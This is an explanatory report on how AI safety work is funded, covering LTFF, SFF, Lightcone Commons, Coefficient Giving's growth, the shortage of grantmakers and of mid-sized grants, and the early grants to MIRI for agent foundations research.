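In 2023 the managers of LTFF, which mainly served individuals and new projects, described fictional but representative grants to show donors what the fund would support at different levels of funding. These examples help donors judge the quality of the next project in line, but because the projects are invented, nobody can check whether they later found money elsewhere.

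LTFF itself depended partly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In the second half of 2023, SFF recommended $564,000 for LTFF, and Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program whose largest funder was also Tallinn, recommended about $198,000. By 2025, LTFF's own giving had shrunk to $1.2 million. In mid-2026, shortly before it became the Transformative AI Fund, LTFF was in transition and hadn't published a payout report for a long time.

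Grant totals do not show whether LTFF's grantmaking declined because it had fewer donations, fewer good applications or too few staff. Whatever the cause, independent researchers had fewer alternatives to LTFF than organizations did. SFF does not fund individuals unless they have already found a fiscal sponsor.

Lightcone Commons may fill some of this gap. It uses the S-process but lets several donors share the cost of grants, and it plans a round every three months. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* lists only four things applicants need to provide: their current work, their plans for the money, the people involved, and some practical details. Individuals can apply without a sponsor, and Lightcone will sponsor them if their work qualifies as charitable. There are still limits on who can benefit. For example, Lightcone considers it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India.

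Applicants also no longer need a Speculation Grant to be considered on equal terms. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, which should give them more time for the ones they understand. But every evaluator may ignore an unusual proposal, whereas SFF's recommenders must at least skim every application. Lightcone's screening team reads everything, but a proposal still needs an evaluator who wants to support it.

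Donors can address this by bringing their own evaluators or by inviting proposals in an area they care about. For example, the nonprofit Ought sponsors a separate application route at Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, and its applications also enter the general round.

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct. Someone who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organization or to 20, even though investigating 20 takes longer. This could discourage small grants like those LTFF used to make.

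Lightcone Commons has decided the grants in its first round and published a report on what it funded. Mowshowitz had expected the round to give out about $20 million. Manifund later estimated $45 million for 2026, a year in which only one round was due to finish, which suggests the final amount was considerably higher. A larger total would show that donors trust the new process, but it would not show which kinds of work the process still leaves out.

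### Why a rejected project may not be neglected

Some applications are weak, and several funders can reject the same project. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from LTFF and Manifund, so two or three funders might now have rejected a researcher who applied only once. Adding up the funders' rejections would exaggerate the amount of unfunded work.

A funder may also decline a good project because someone else is already paying for it. In late 2023, SFF used Lightspeed's decisions to avoid giving applicants too much. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli research group, looks neglected in SFF's column because it received nothing in that round, but Lightspeed had awarded it $339,900.

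Rejections from several funders may be less independent than they look. Mowshowitz has evaluated grants for both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, announced in *Open Thread 428* that he had also helped evaluate SFF's 2026 applications. If such evaluators share a blind spot, an applicant can get the same objection from each funder.

Application records omit people who never apply. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and was a recommender in 2026, publicly urged anyone with a suitable project to apply to SFF, writing that he wanted to make sure people didn't miss the deadline (Shapira, 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). This suggests he thought good applicants might not know about the fund, but it doesn't show how many there were or what they worked on.

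A follow-up of everyone who applied to one round would settle much of this. Researchers would record what kind of work each applicant proposed, whether anyone examined the application closely, and why it was rejected, if it was. A year or two later, they would find out which rejected projects had found money elsewhere and which had shrunk or stopped. Independent reviewers could score a sample of the original applications without knowing the outcome, which would help distinguish weak projects from good ones the funder missed.

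The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already has much of the information needed to explain why a kind of work went unfunded, because its recommenders put numbers on the applications they evaluate. SFF lets recommenders publish theirs, provided they protect applicants' privacy and the identity of anonymous colleagues. If most recommenders examined a kind of work and gave it a value near zero, it went unfunded because of their judgment. If several valued it highly but the money ran out first, the budget was the obstacle. If nobody gave it a number, it probably never received a proper evaluation. Learning about people who never applied would require a separate survey of those working in the field or trying to enter it.

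## Is money or people the scarcer resource?

For more than a decade, people in AI safety have disagreed about whether a lack of money or a lack of people holds the field back. They call a field funding-constrained when good projects can't get money, and talent-constrained when funders can't find enough good people or projects to support. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of leaders and from insiders' estimates. The answer has shifted as large donors came and went.

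### What leaders said in the late 2010s

*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) is an early statement of the case that talent is the scarcer resource. Benjamin Todd wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He thought effective altruists were making a serious mistake by treating doing good mainly as moving money. In his view, too many planned to take well-paid jobs and donate instead of building the expertise to do the work themselves. AI safety was one of his examples, because some donors there were ready to give more. Training a researcher takes longer than raising money.

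Surveys of leaders seemed to support him. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported significant talent shortages, based on responses from people at a leaders' meeting that August. The charity repeated most of the questions for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), and organizations rated themselves 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 out of 4 for funding constraint. Leaders thought the movement's main bottleneck was turning moderately engaged people into dedicated ones. In a similar survey in 2019, the ratings were 3 out of 5 for talent and 1 out of 5 for funding.

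These ratings are weak evidence about money for AI safety. They cover the whole effective altruist movement, including animal charities, and they come from people who already worked at funded organizations. People whose projects had ended for lack of money were unlikely to be at the meeting. Three of the 2017 respondents worked for 80,000 Hours itself.

"Talent" also turned out to be too vague. 80,000 Hours added a warning in April 2019 that the term had caused confusion, and said it now preferred to discuss the specific skills that particular problems needed. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* summarizes a different objection from Vipul Naik, that a "talent-constrained" organization may simply be paying too little. Suppose a nonprofit can't find a suitable engineer for $90,000, but three good candidates would take the job for $250,000. Its director will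 report a talent shortage, although a donation that covered the higher salary would end it.

Higher pay can't quickly produce someone with 15 years' experience in a field that barely existed 15 years ago. But Coefficient Giving evidently accepts part of Naik's point, because in 2026 it was encouraging its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries.

### The FTX money and its collapse

By August 2021, 80,000 Hours had added another note to Todd's essay, pointing readers to an update on how the balance between funding and people had changed. The balance changed again within months, when Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's main backers, set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. The fund closed that November when the exchange went bankrupt.

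The Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to an estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. That is about 70 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave to the field in all of 2023. The grants included $5 million for Ought's research software, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University and $30,000 for prizes at a conference. Even so, the fund accepted only about 4 percent of applications.

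Many organizations that received grants after August 11 had to return the money during the bankruptcy. Others had planned around promised grants that never came. The $32 million estimate may also be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier grants.

Some people had left jobs to start AI safety projects because funding suddenly seemed plentiful. There were perhaps hundreds, though that number is a guess. They were still in the field when funding fell back, so more projects competed for roughly the old amount. This raised the bar for funding, so a founder who would have won a grant in early 2022 could fail a year later with the same proposal.

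### The lean years of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, SFF and Lightspeed together about $30 million, and LTFF about $4.3 million. Many people still went unfunded, but money was not the only limit. MATS, which trains new researchers, had 460 applicants for about 60 places in its summer 2023 program, which cost less than $1 million to run. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* treats this as a sign that the field was short of experienced researchers who could act as mentors, rather than talented applicants or the money to fund them.

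A useful test from the same source is whether the field would gain more from one extra talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. The money is worth more if good candidates are waiting for jobs, because it can hire another one, and the person is worth more if the money would otherwise go unspent. In 2023, extra money was probably worth more for newcomers and extra people for mentoring, a difference that an average over both would have hidden.

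A later survey does little to settle the matter. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours surveyed 25 people at a meeting of organizations that support the effective altruist movement. Their *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered those organizations' funding needs and the skills they wanted. Respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills. A shorter version sent to other organizations drew only seven responses. This small group of leaders can describe its own hiring problems but is poorly placed to judge whether independent alignment researchers will have enough money to live on next year.

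Open Philanthropy was spending on technical research more slowly than its chief executive wanted, so some of the funding shortage that applicants felt in 2024 was due to a shortage of grantmakers.

### How technical grants tripled

The best evidence for that shortage comes from the team itself. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, who had joined a year earlier, reports that the technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Its staff tripled over the same period, and he says the team thinks the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same.

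If that is true, the team had been missing chances to fund good work. Suppose its first $40 million did an average of 20 units of good per million dollars. If no other projects of that quality were available, the next $100 million would have gone to weaker ones, worth perhaps 12 units per million, and the overall average would have fallen to about 14. If the average stayed at 20, the added grants were as good as the earlier ones. Those projects either had already been going without money or could have started sooner with help.

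Changes in the field are another possible explanation. Between the two years, better AI models made safety research more productive and training programs produced more researchers, so some of the projects the team funded in 2025 may not have been possible in 2024.

The claim about quality is also a self-assessment by the people who chose the grants, in many cases made before the research could have produced results. Mendel published it, without scores, in a post meant to recruit colleagues. A grantmaker might sincerely overrate a project after working on it for months, and a team that had spent three times as much would be reluctant to conclude that the extra money had gone to mediocre work.

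Mendel's examples are more persuasive than the overall rating. In one, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing power. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They started a company called Theorem, and both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A record of rejected applications would not have shown this gap, because Gross had asked for only $10,000.

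In a comment on the post, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that without Mendel, the organization would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The commenter knew those areas less well than Mendel, who could suggest better projects, evaluate proposals faster and defend them to colleagues. The commenter suspected that the team was overlooking other areas of similar size because it had no one who knew them. The largest funder can therefore underfund a kind of research because nobody on its staff understands it well enough to argue for it.

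Hiring such people has been difficult. Mendel was the only candidate left under consideration when he was hired, and in late 2025 the team still had only three grant investigators. Coefficient Giving said in a job advertisement that more staff would let it reopen its request for proposals, perhaps permanently. Mendel thought most suitable people were settled in research and did not want to leave. The shortage also came partly from the team's reluctance to lower its hiring standards further, which he acknowledged might be a mistake.

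### Are there really too few grantmakers?

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do the direct work of investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though he calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. He had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, where he regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the bar for funding rejected or delayed, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He was also recruiting for the profession, but his first-hand account is better evidence than a general impression that good projects exist.

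In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser made a similar appeal in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and thought that making one fewer hire would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year.

Marcus Abramovitch doubted this. Extrapolating from older estimates, he put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 1,400, and he assumed there were about 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. Many of those workers were employed by companies or governments and didn't need grants. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially since many grants were renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and argued that if good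 projects were scarcer than money, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

His ratio doesn't show how long a good grant takes, which neither side measured. But his last point is good, because people who could found an organization are also scarce. Hiring one of them to look for founders makes sense only if they will find more than one.

### Five groups that could each use $10 million

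On May 17, Scott Alexander raised a more specific objection, asking why good organizations still had funding gaps if Coefficient Giving had money but was short of staff. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million in ways Coefficient Giving would consider beneficial: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which publishes the AI news site Transformer. He had not thought the list through and meant it only to show that such groups existed.

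SFF's part-time recommenders, who have included Alexander, direct millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgments about which groups seem good and underfunded. Alexander reasoned that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, or grantmaking is too difficult for this approach and SFF is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied the next day with four reasons a group could have a funding gap even if Coefficient Giving agreed it was performing well. These reasons suggest different shortages.

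| Why the gap remains | What is scarce | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| The group wants more varied funders | Money from donors other than Coefficient Giving | Another donor |
| It could use more money, but below Coefficient Giving's bar | Nothing that Coefficient Giving would recognize | A lower bar, or a donor who values the work more highly |
| It gained room for more funding soon after its last grant | Staff time to check again | A quick review by any funder |
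| It is waiting for a renewal or expansion | Staff time to investigate | More grantmakers or shorter investigations |

He added that Alexander's information might sometimes be out of date, because a group could have just won a large, unannounced grant.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually, so outsiders can't tell which reason applied to each. Larks, a reader, suggested that he tell SFF the reasons, which would take little effort and would help its recommenders avoid gaps that Coefficient Giving was about to fill. In SFF's simulation of a larger 2025 budget, METR would have received an extra $1.21 million. That supports Alexander's view that METR had room for more funding, but doesn't show that it could use $10 million well.

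Muehlhauser guessed that Coefficient Giving was also happy to fund many of SFF's recipients, but that one of the four reasons had held back the funding. In a few cases, he had specific information that made him doubt SFF's grant. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and starting new organizations, whereas SFF almost entirely responds to applications. This resolves most of Alexander's dilemma, because responding to applications is the easier job and SFF can do it well, while Coefficient Giving lacks people for the harder work.

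It does not explain why groups whose only problem was the queue had to wait. A quick grant from a part-time evaluator might have been enough for them. Another commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell answered in June that, as far as he could tell, the field was already demanding less rigor than a year earlier. By September Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, but it still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

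### Projects that nobody proposes

Another reason Muehlhauser's team wants more staff is that it believes neither it nor other funders receive a promising application for most of the activities it would like to see. Its examples include policy work in important countries that others have overlooked, better reporting of AI incidents, and technology for verifying that countries comply with AI treaties.

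Its answer is active grantmaking, in which staff recruit a founder for a missing project and then adapt the plan to that person's strengths and views. Muehlhauser says much of the team's success has come from finding people outside its own network. He acknowledges that founders are also scarce, but thinks grantmakers with more time could find more of them.

For these projects, people are clearly scarcer than money. But the funder is partly responsible for the absence of applications, because its team closed the request for proposals on AI governance to free staff for active grantmaking. That left applicants with good ideas for projects not on the team's list one fewer way to reach the team. Active grantmaking fills the gaps a funder can see, so it may not help a field whose value the funder doubts or has never considered.

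Buhl, who had done some work helping new organizations start, also objected that it is hard to pass on a vision to someone else, and that anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably already doing something equally good. Coefficient Giving can point to successes, but it has not published how many searches end without a founder.

### More money through the same few people

Total funding kept rising quickly in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI models safely, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

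Those three grants come to nearly $300 million. Very large grants are a sensible way to spend more when staff are scarce, because investigating one $70 million renewal takes far less time than investigating 70 newcomers who want $1 million each. But they can leave the newcomers no better off, because a field's budget can triple without funders reading many more proposals carefully.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, could add much more money. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at $37.8 billion, at a company valuation of $380 billion. When Anthropic later listed its shares, its valuation reached $1.5 trillion, and the pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.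 Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares.

Even one percent of the founders' pledges would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026. But nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. The donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a savings program for American children. The value of the pledges also rises and falls with the share price.

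Much of the money can't arrive yet, because many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly to prepare for these donations, since an organization needs time to hire and plan before it can use a large donation well. As in the FTX period, a group may expand for donors who never give, but it is less likely than it was then to have to return what it receives. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that employees earned their shares legitimately, so even a collapse of the AI industry would not lead to clawbacks like those after FTX.

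The new donors will also need advice, and many will probably turn to the same small group of grantmakers. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, an organization that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some AI safety groups can therefore be short of money even when the field as a whole has plenty. Several funders may compete to support the next expansion of METR or Redwood, while a new group may wait months for someone to read its proposal. An established group may need a second donor before it can accept more from its first, and a lobbying organization may be unable to take most foundation money.

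## Between the first small grant and major support

A group that has spent its first small grant well often needs several hundred thousand dollars next to hire a team. If the small funds can't afford that and the largest funder prefers bigger grants, good projects could stall just after showing promise. Average grant sizes in 2025, calculated from the totals in Manifund's November bulletin, seem consistent with this.

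| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $42,000 |
| LTFF | $1.2M | 20 | $60,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 |
| SFF | $35M | 88 | $400,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M |

However, a mean can be far from what any grantee received. A funder that makes nine grants of $100,000 and one of $10 million has a mean of $1.09 million. Coefficient Giving's mean also depends on which grants one counts. Its technical safety team gave $157 million in more than 200 grants in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's annual letter, so that team's mean was below $785,000, less than half the figure in the table. Manifund's mean also depends on the count, since an earlier count of 234 grants for the same $6 million gives a mean of only $26,000.

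### Who makes mid-sized grants?

Published grant lists show that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave most of its 2025 money in mid-sized grants. Of the 88 grants in that round, 42 were at least $200,000 but less than $1 million. They came to about $19 million, or 56 percent of the money. A few of them went to biosecurity groups such as SecureBio, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the whole round at 86 percent.

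But a mid-sized grant doesn't always go to a mid-sized organization. METR, which received $548,000, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which received $756,000, are well-known groups with other large donors. The $336,000 grant to the Singapore AI Safety Hub is probably closer to what people have in mind when they worry about this stage. Sixteen of the 42 grants included conditional matching money, and six of those would have been under $200,000 without it. PIBBSS, a research organization, is listed at just over $1 million, but only $20,000 of that was guaranteed.

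The largest funder makes mid-sized grants too. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $244,728 to a University of Chicago fellowship program on existential risk, and its grant list also includes $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy. These examples don't show how common such grants are, but the technical team's total sets a minimum for the number under $1 million. If more than 200 grants shared $157 million, at most 157 could have been $1 million or larger, so at least 44 were smaller. The real number is probably much higher, because multimillion-dollar grants, such as the team's $2.59 million for computing power at Berkeley, leave less for the others.

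Academics have further options. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes a 2026 Schmidt Sciences call for interpretability research, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. It also describes a $500,000 award to three of the university's researchers for AI safety. The UK's Alignment Project made 60 awards in its first round. They average at most £450,000, since AISI and its partners have put together £27 million in total.

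Plenty of mid-sized money is available, but much of it pays for defined research projects. If there is a gap, it is in general support for young organizations. Apart Research, which finds and trains new safety researchers, had little trouble raising money for specific projects before 2025, but it depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF for the salaries and running costs of the organization as a whole.

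### The cost of investigating a small grant

Checking a $300,000 grant can take nearly as long as checking one for $3 million, which puts the smaller grant at a severe disadvantage when staff time is scarcer than money.

In the earlier example, the funder's bar is 12 units of good per million dollars. A $3 million grant worth 14 units per million does 6 units more good than the same money would do at the bar. A $300,000 grant would have to be worth 32 units per million to add as much. If each grant takes 60 hours to investigate, a sensible grantmaker with a full calendar will pass over a small project worth 30 per million and pick the large one worth 14, even though the small one is more than twice as good per dollar.

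Tiny grants look even less worthwhile by this arithmetic, but some funds specialize in them and vet them lightly. Those funds have limits too. LTFF's grants generally ranged from $5,000 to $200,000, and one of its managers guessed that even with about twice the donations, it would favor independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations.

The example also leaves out what a funder learns from a small grant. A $300,000 grant may show that a team deserves $3 million next year, which is a reason to spend 60 hours evaluating it now. Coefficient Giving's chief executive accepts this argument. A funder can also pay someone else to do the checking, as Open Philanthropy did in 2024 when it gave the research nonprofit FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to other researchers.

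The other obstacle is the demand for a track record. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for donations to that fund, complains that some other funders want extensive records from applicants or accept applications only at certain times of the year. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, Oliver Habryka similarly criticized Longview, saying that it had to choose grants that would look credible to its donors and that this ruled out most of the valuable ones. Habryka was hardly neutral, since he was about to launch a rival way of giving. Still, a training program can't show where its graduates ended up until it has had some, and it needs staff to train them.

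A group with three months of cash can also fail while waiting for an annual funding round. SFF's quick Speculation Grants help with this, and Habryka told Chen that organizations had come to rely on them. He said that in 2026 SFF suddenly stopped making these grants to advocacy groups, which held up between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 organizations.

### Todd's case for early donors

Todd thought individual donors could help with early funding. Open Philanthropy was large and short of staff, so it could easily miss individuals, new organizations that needed less than $250,000, and anyone who needed money quickly. Smaller donors could act as "angel donors", named after the investors who back companies at the very start. They would find promising groups, pay for the first year or so, and then introduce them to Open Philanthropy, which could pay for their expansion.

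This can make an early gift much more valuable than it looks. Suppose a donor gives $200,000 to a new group whose first year is worth 12 units per million, which only matches the large funder's bar. The gift achieves 2.4 units. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the large funder later gives the group $2 million, and that money would achieve 20 units per million there instead of 12 elsewhere, the expected gain is another 3.2 units. The total is 5.6 units from $200,000, or 28 per million.

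More than half of that value depends on the large funder taking over. If that funder has excluded the field, or has no time to look at the project, the early donor has paid for an ordinary project and left its founders with a payroll they can't meet. Angel donors also run out of money at roughly Todd's $250,000 threshold, and some organizations get stuck just above it.

### Apart and Arkose

Apart Research ran into funding trouble at this stage in 2025. It runs weekend research contests around the world and gives the most promising participants several months of guidance. By that spring it had attracted more than 3,500 participants, and its programs had produced 22 peer-reviewed papers. It had raised about $680,000 over the previous 12 months, but its money would run out in June.

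Apart Research asked for $954,800 in a public appeal on Manifund, which would pay for eight staff and their programs for a year. It needed $238,700 to continue for three months. With only $120,000, it would have to cut staff and end all its programs.

Apart had been confident that LTFF would renew its support. Apart says the LTFF evaluator handling its application ranked it second among all the proposals on their list, and that LTFF rejected it only because the grant was too big for the fund's reduced budget. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped, and Apart felt it never had a proper chance to answer the staff's doubts. But Apart also blamed itself for expanding on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024.

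Apart Research survived, but in November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in the spring budget. It had run five contests since June, including its largest yet that month, with over 1,000 participants. A skeptical funder could conclude that the contests never needed eight people. Apart would answer that finding talent is the cheap part, and that it lacked the staff to guide all the qualified people it found. It was asking for $80,000 to $100,000 for each of three new hires, which a small fund could manage.

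Arkose held one-on-one calls with experienced machine learning researchers and engineers who were new to AI safety, 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Most said the first call had sped up their involvement, though people tend to be kind when an organization asks about its own work. Arkose applied to every major funder in this area. Shortly before it closed, it reported that several funders had said it was close to their bar but not quite there. It had little money left and almost no feedback to go on, so it closed rather than redesign its program.

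Apart and Arkose both trained or recruited people, and both ran short of general support in mid-2025. LTFF apparently liked Apart but didn't have the money to fund it, whereas the funders that considered Arkose could have funded it but preferred other things. Arkose may have been a good project that fell slightly below a sensible funding bar. Both accounts come from the applicants, however, and funders may well soften a rejection by saying a proposal came close.

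### Organizations that got through, or skipped the middle

FAR.AI is the obvious success. It began in 2022 and studies, among other things, how to make AI systems robust against attack. During 2025 it secured over $30 million in commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, and it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

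If the grant records compiled in Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* are right, though, FAR.AI's earlier funding included million-dollar grants almost from the start, and its mid-sized grants came afterwards. The page lists general-support grants of $2 million and $1.1 million in January 2023, then $464,000 that July and $383,000 in 2024. SFF's $919,000 in 2025, most of it matching money, would be only about 3 percent of the $30 million.

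The training program MATS comes closer to steady growth. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The first class had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time and employs a few dozen. Open Philanthropy made the small first grant itself and kept funding the program, so MATS didn't need an angel donor. Coefficient Giving uses MATS to illustrate how early grants can succeed, so the example was selected for its success. MATS also started when the field was so small that a grant investigator could know most of the people in it.

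Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to speed up alignment theory by having AI systems do part of the work, never had a middle stage. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June 2026 and the announcement of its grant to July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

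An organization that new has no track record, so Coefficient Giving must have been judging its leader, Geoffrey Irving, and his plan. So funders do waive the usual proof for founders whose earlier work they trust. A founder without such a reputation has to build one at the new organization, but it is hard to raise the money to do that without the reputation.

### Has the gap closed in 2026?

More money is available for mid-sized grants than a year ago. If SFF divided its $63.1 million 2026 main round in the same proportions as in 2025, about $35 million went to mid-sized grants, up from $19 million in 2025. Lightcone Commons adds another source, and Resolution has set aside a small part of its own grant to support alignment research elsewhere.

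Very large grants have grown faster. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It is encouraging its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets, and Project Tailwind is looking for people to start ambitious new organizations. A four-person group with decent results and modest plans fits neither description very well, though the faster investigations that Coefficient Giving introduced this year should reduce the work of considering such a group.

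Staffing a group at this stage is also becoming more expensive. Apart's 2025 budget allowed about $86,000 for each member of staff. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually do, and Coefficient Giving wants its best grantees to compete on salary too. At $150,000 each, eight people would cost $1.2 million before rent or travel, and SFF recommended only five grants that large in 2025. A small group that doesn't raise salaries may lose its best people to organizations that have just received large grants.

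Funders also take time to pay out the money they announce. Habryka told Chen that he expected funders to commit a great deal in 2026 but hand out very little of it. Coefficient Giving and SFF have since moved faster than that suggests. But a large round that pays out in the autumn would have come too late for a group in Apart's position in the spring of 2025.

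## Agent foundations after the turn to prosaic alignment

When Todd wrote in 2024 that most agent foundations work fell below Open Philanthropy's bar, Open Philanthropy had already supported the field's main organization for years and published its doubts about the research in unusual detail. Agent foundations is therefore a good case for studying how much of a funding gap comes from a funder's judgment of the work.

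### Trusting a smarter successor

Agent foundations studies idealized agents, and much of it concerns how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Textbook models of decision-making usually put the agent outside the world it reasons about, as a chess player sits outside the board. But a real AI system is part of the world. It runs on hardware it might be able to alter, and it might help design its own replacement.

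Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and it is considering building a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions because it can't predict them in detail. It could try to argue in general terms instead that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that whatever it does will therefore be safe.

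If an AI and its successor use the same rules of proof, then to show that whatever the successor proves is true, the AI would have to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out. A system that can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" can already prove P. If it could prove that conditional for every statement, it would therefore prove false statements too. The AI can still approve a successor with weaker rules of proof, but each later successor would need weaker rules still.

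Researchers call this the tiling problem because they want each agent to pass the same property on to the next, like a row of identical tiles. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) gives two reasons to work on it. The first is to learn when an AI system that can modify itself would choose to keep the properties that make it safe, even if it changes everything else. The second is to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI system more intelligent than they are.

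One way around Löb's theorem is to replace proof with probability. This requires a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or disprove, a problem known as logical uncertainty. In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found a method called logical induction, which treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. The method sets these prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. An agent that reasons this way can, to some extent, trust its own future judgments. Logical induction is far too slow to use on real problems, but it shows that such reasoning is possible.

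Supporters think experiments on present models can't replace this work, because present models are weak enough for people to check much of what they do. They argue that nobody could check a far more capable system in the same way, so people would have to base their trust in it on general principles. Skeptics reply that a theorem about an idealized agent may not apply to a neural network, which nobody designed to follow rules of proof. The two sides disagree largely about whether it is harder to generalize from today's models to much stronger ones or from idealized agents to real ones.

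### MIRI's grants and the doubts that came with them

MIRI, the field's first home, was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it changed its name and made agent foundations its main work. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

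Open Philanthropy first examined MIRI's research at length. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered especially good, and four technical advisors, seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student reviewed them. The advisors included Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisors then discussed it for a day.

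Most reviewers thought the work was technically difficult but unimpressive. The staff compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036.

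Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It thought it could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million, and chose the amount that best signaled its attitude. It funded MIRI partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early and approached it differently from everyone else. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as its largest so far.

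The grants then grew considerably, though the doubts remained.

| Year | Amount | Period | What decided the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong reservations, set against other benefits |
| 2017 | $3.75M | 3 years | A very positive outside review, and less worry about signaling an endorsement |
| 2019 | $2.65M | 2 years | The combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.70M | 2 years | The same committee |

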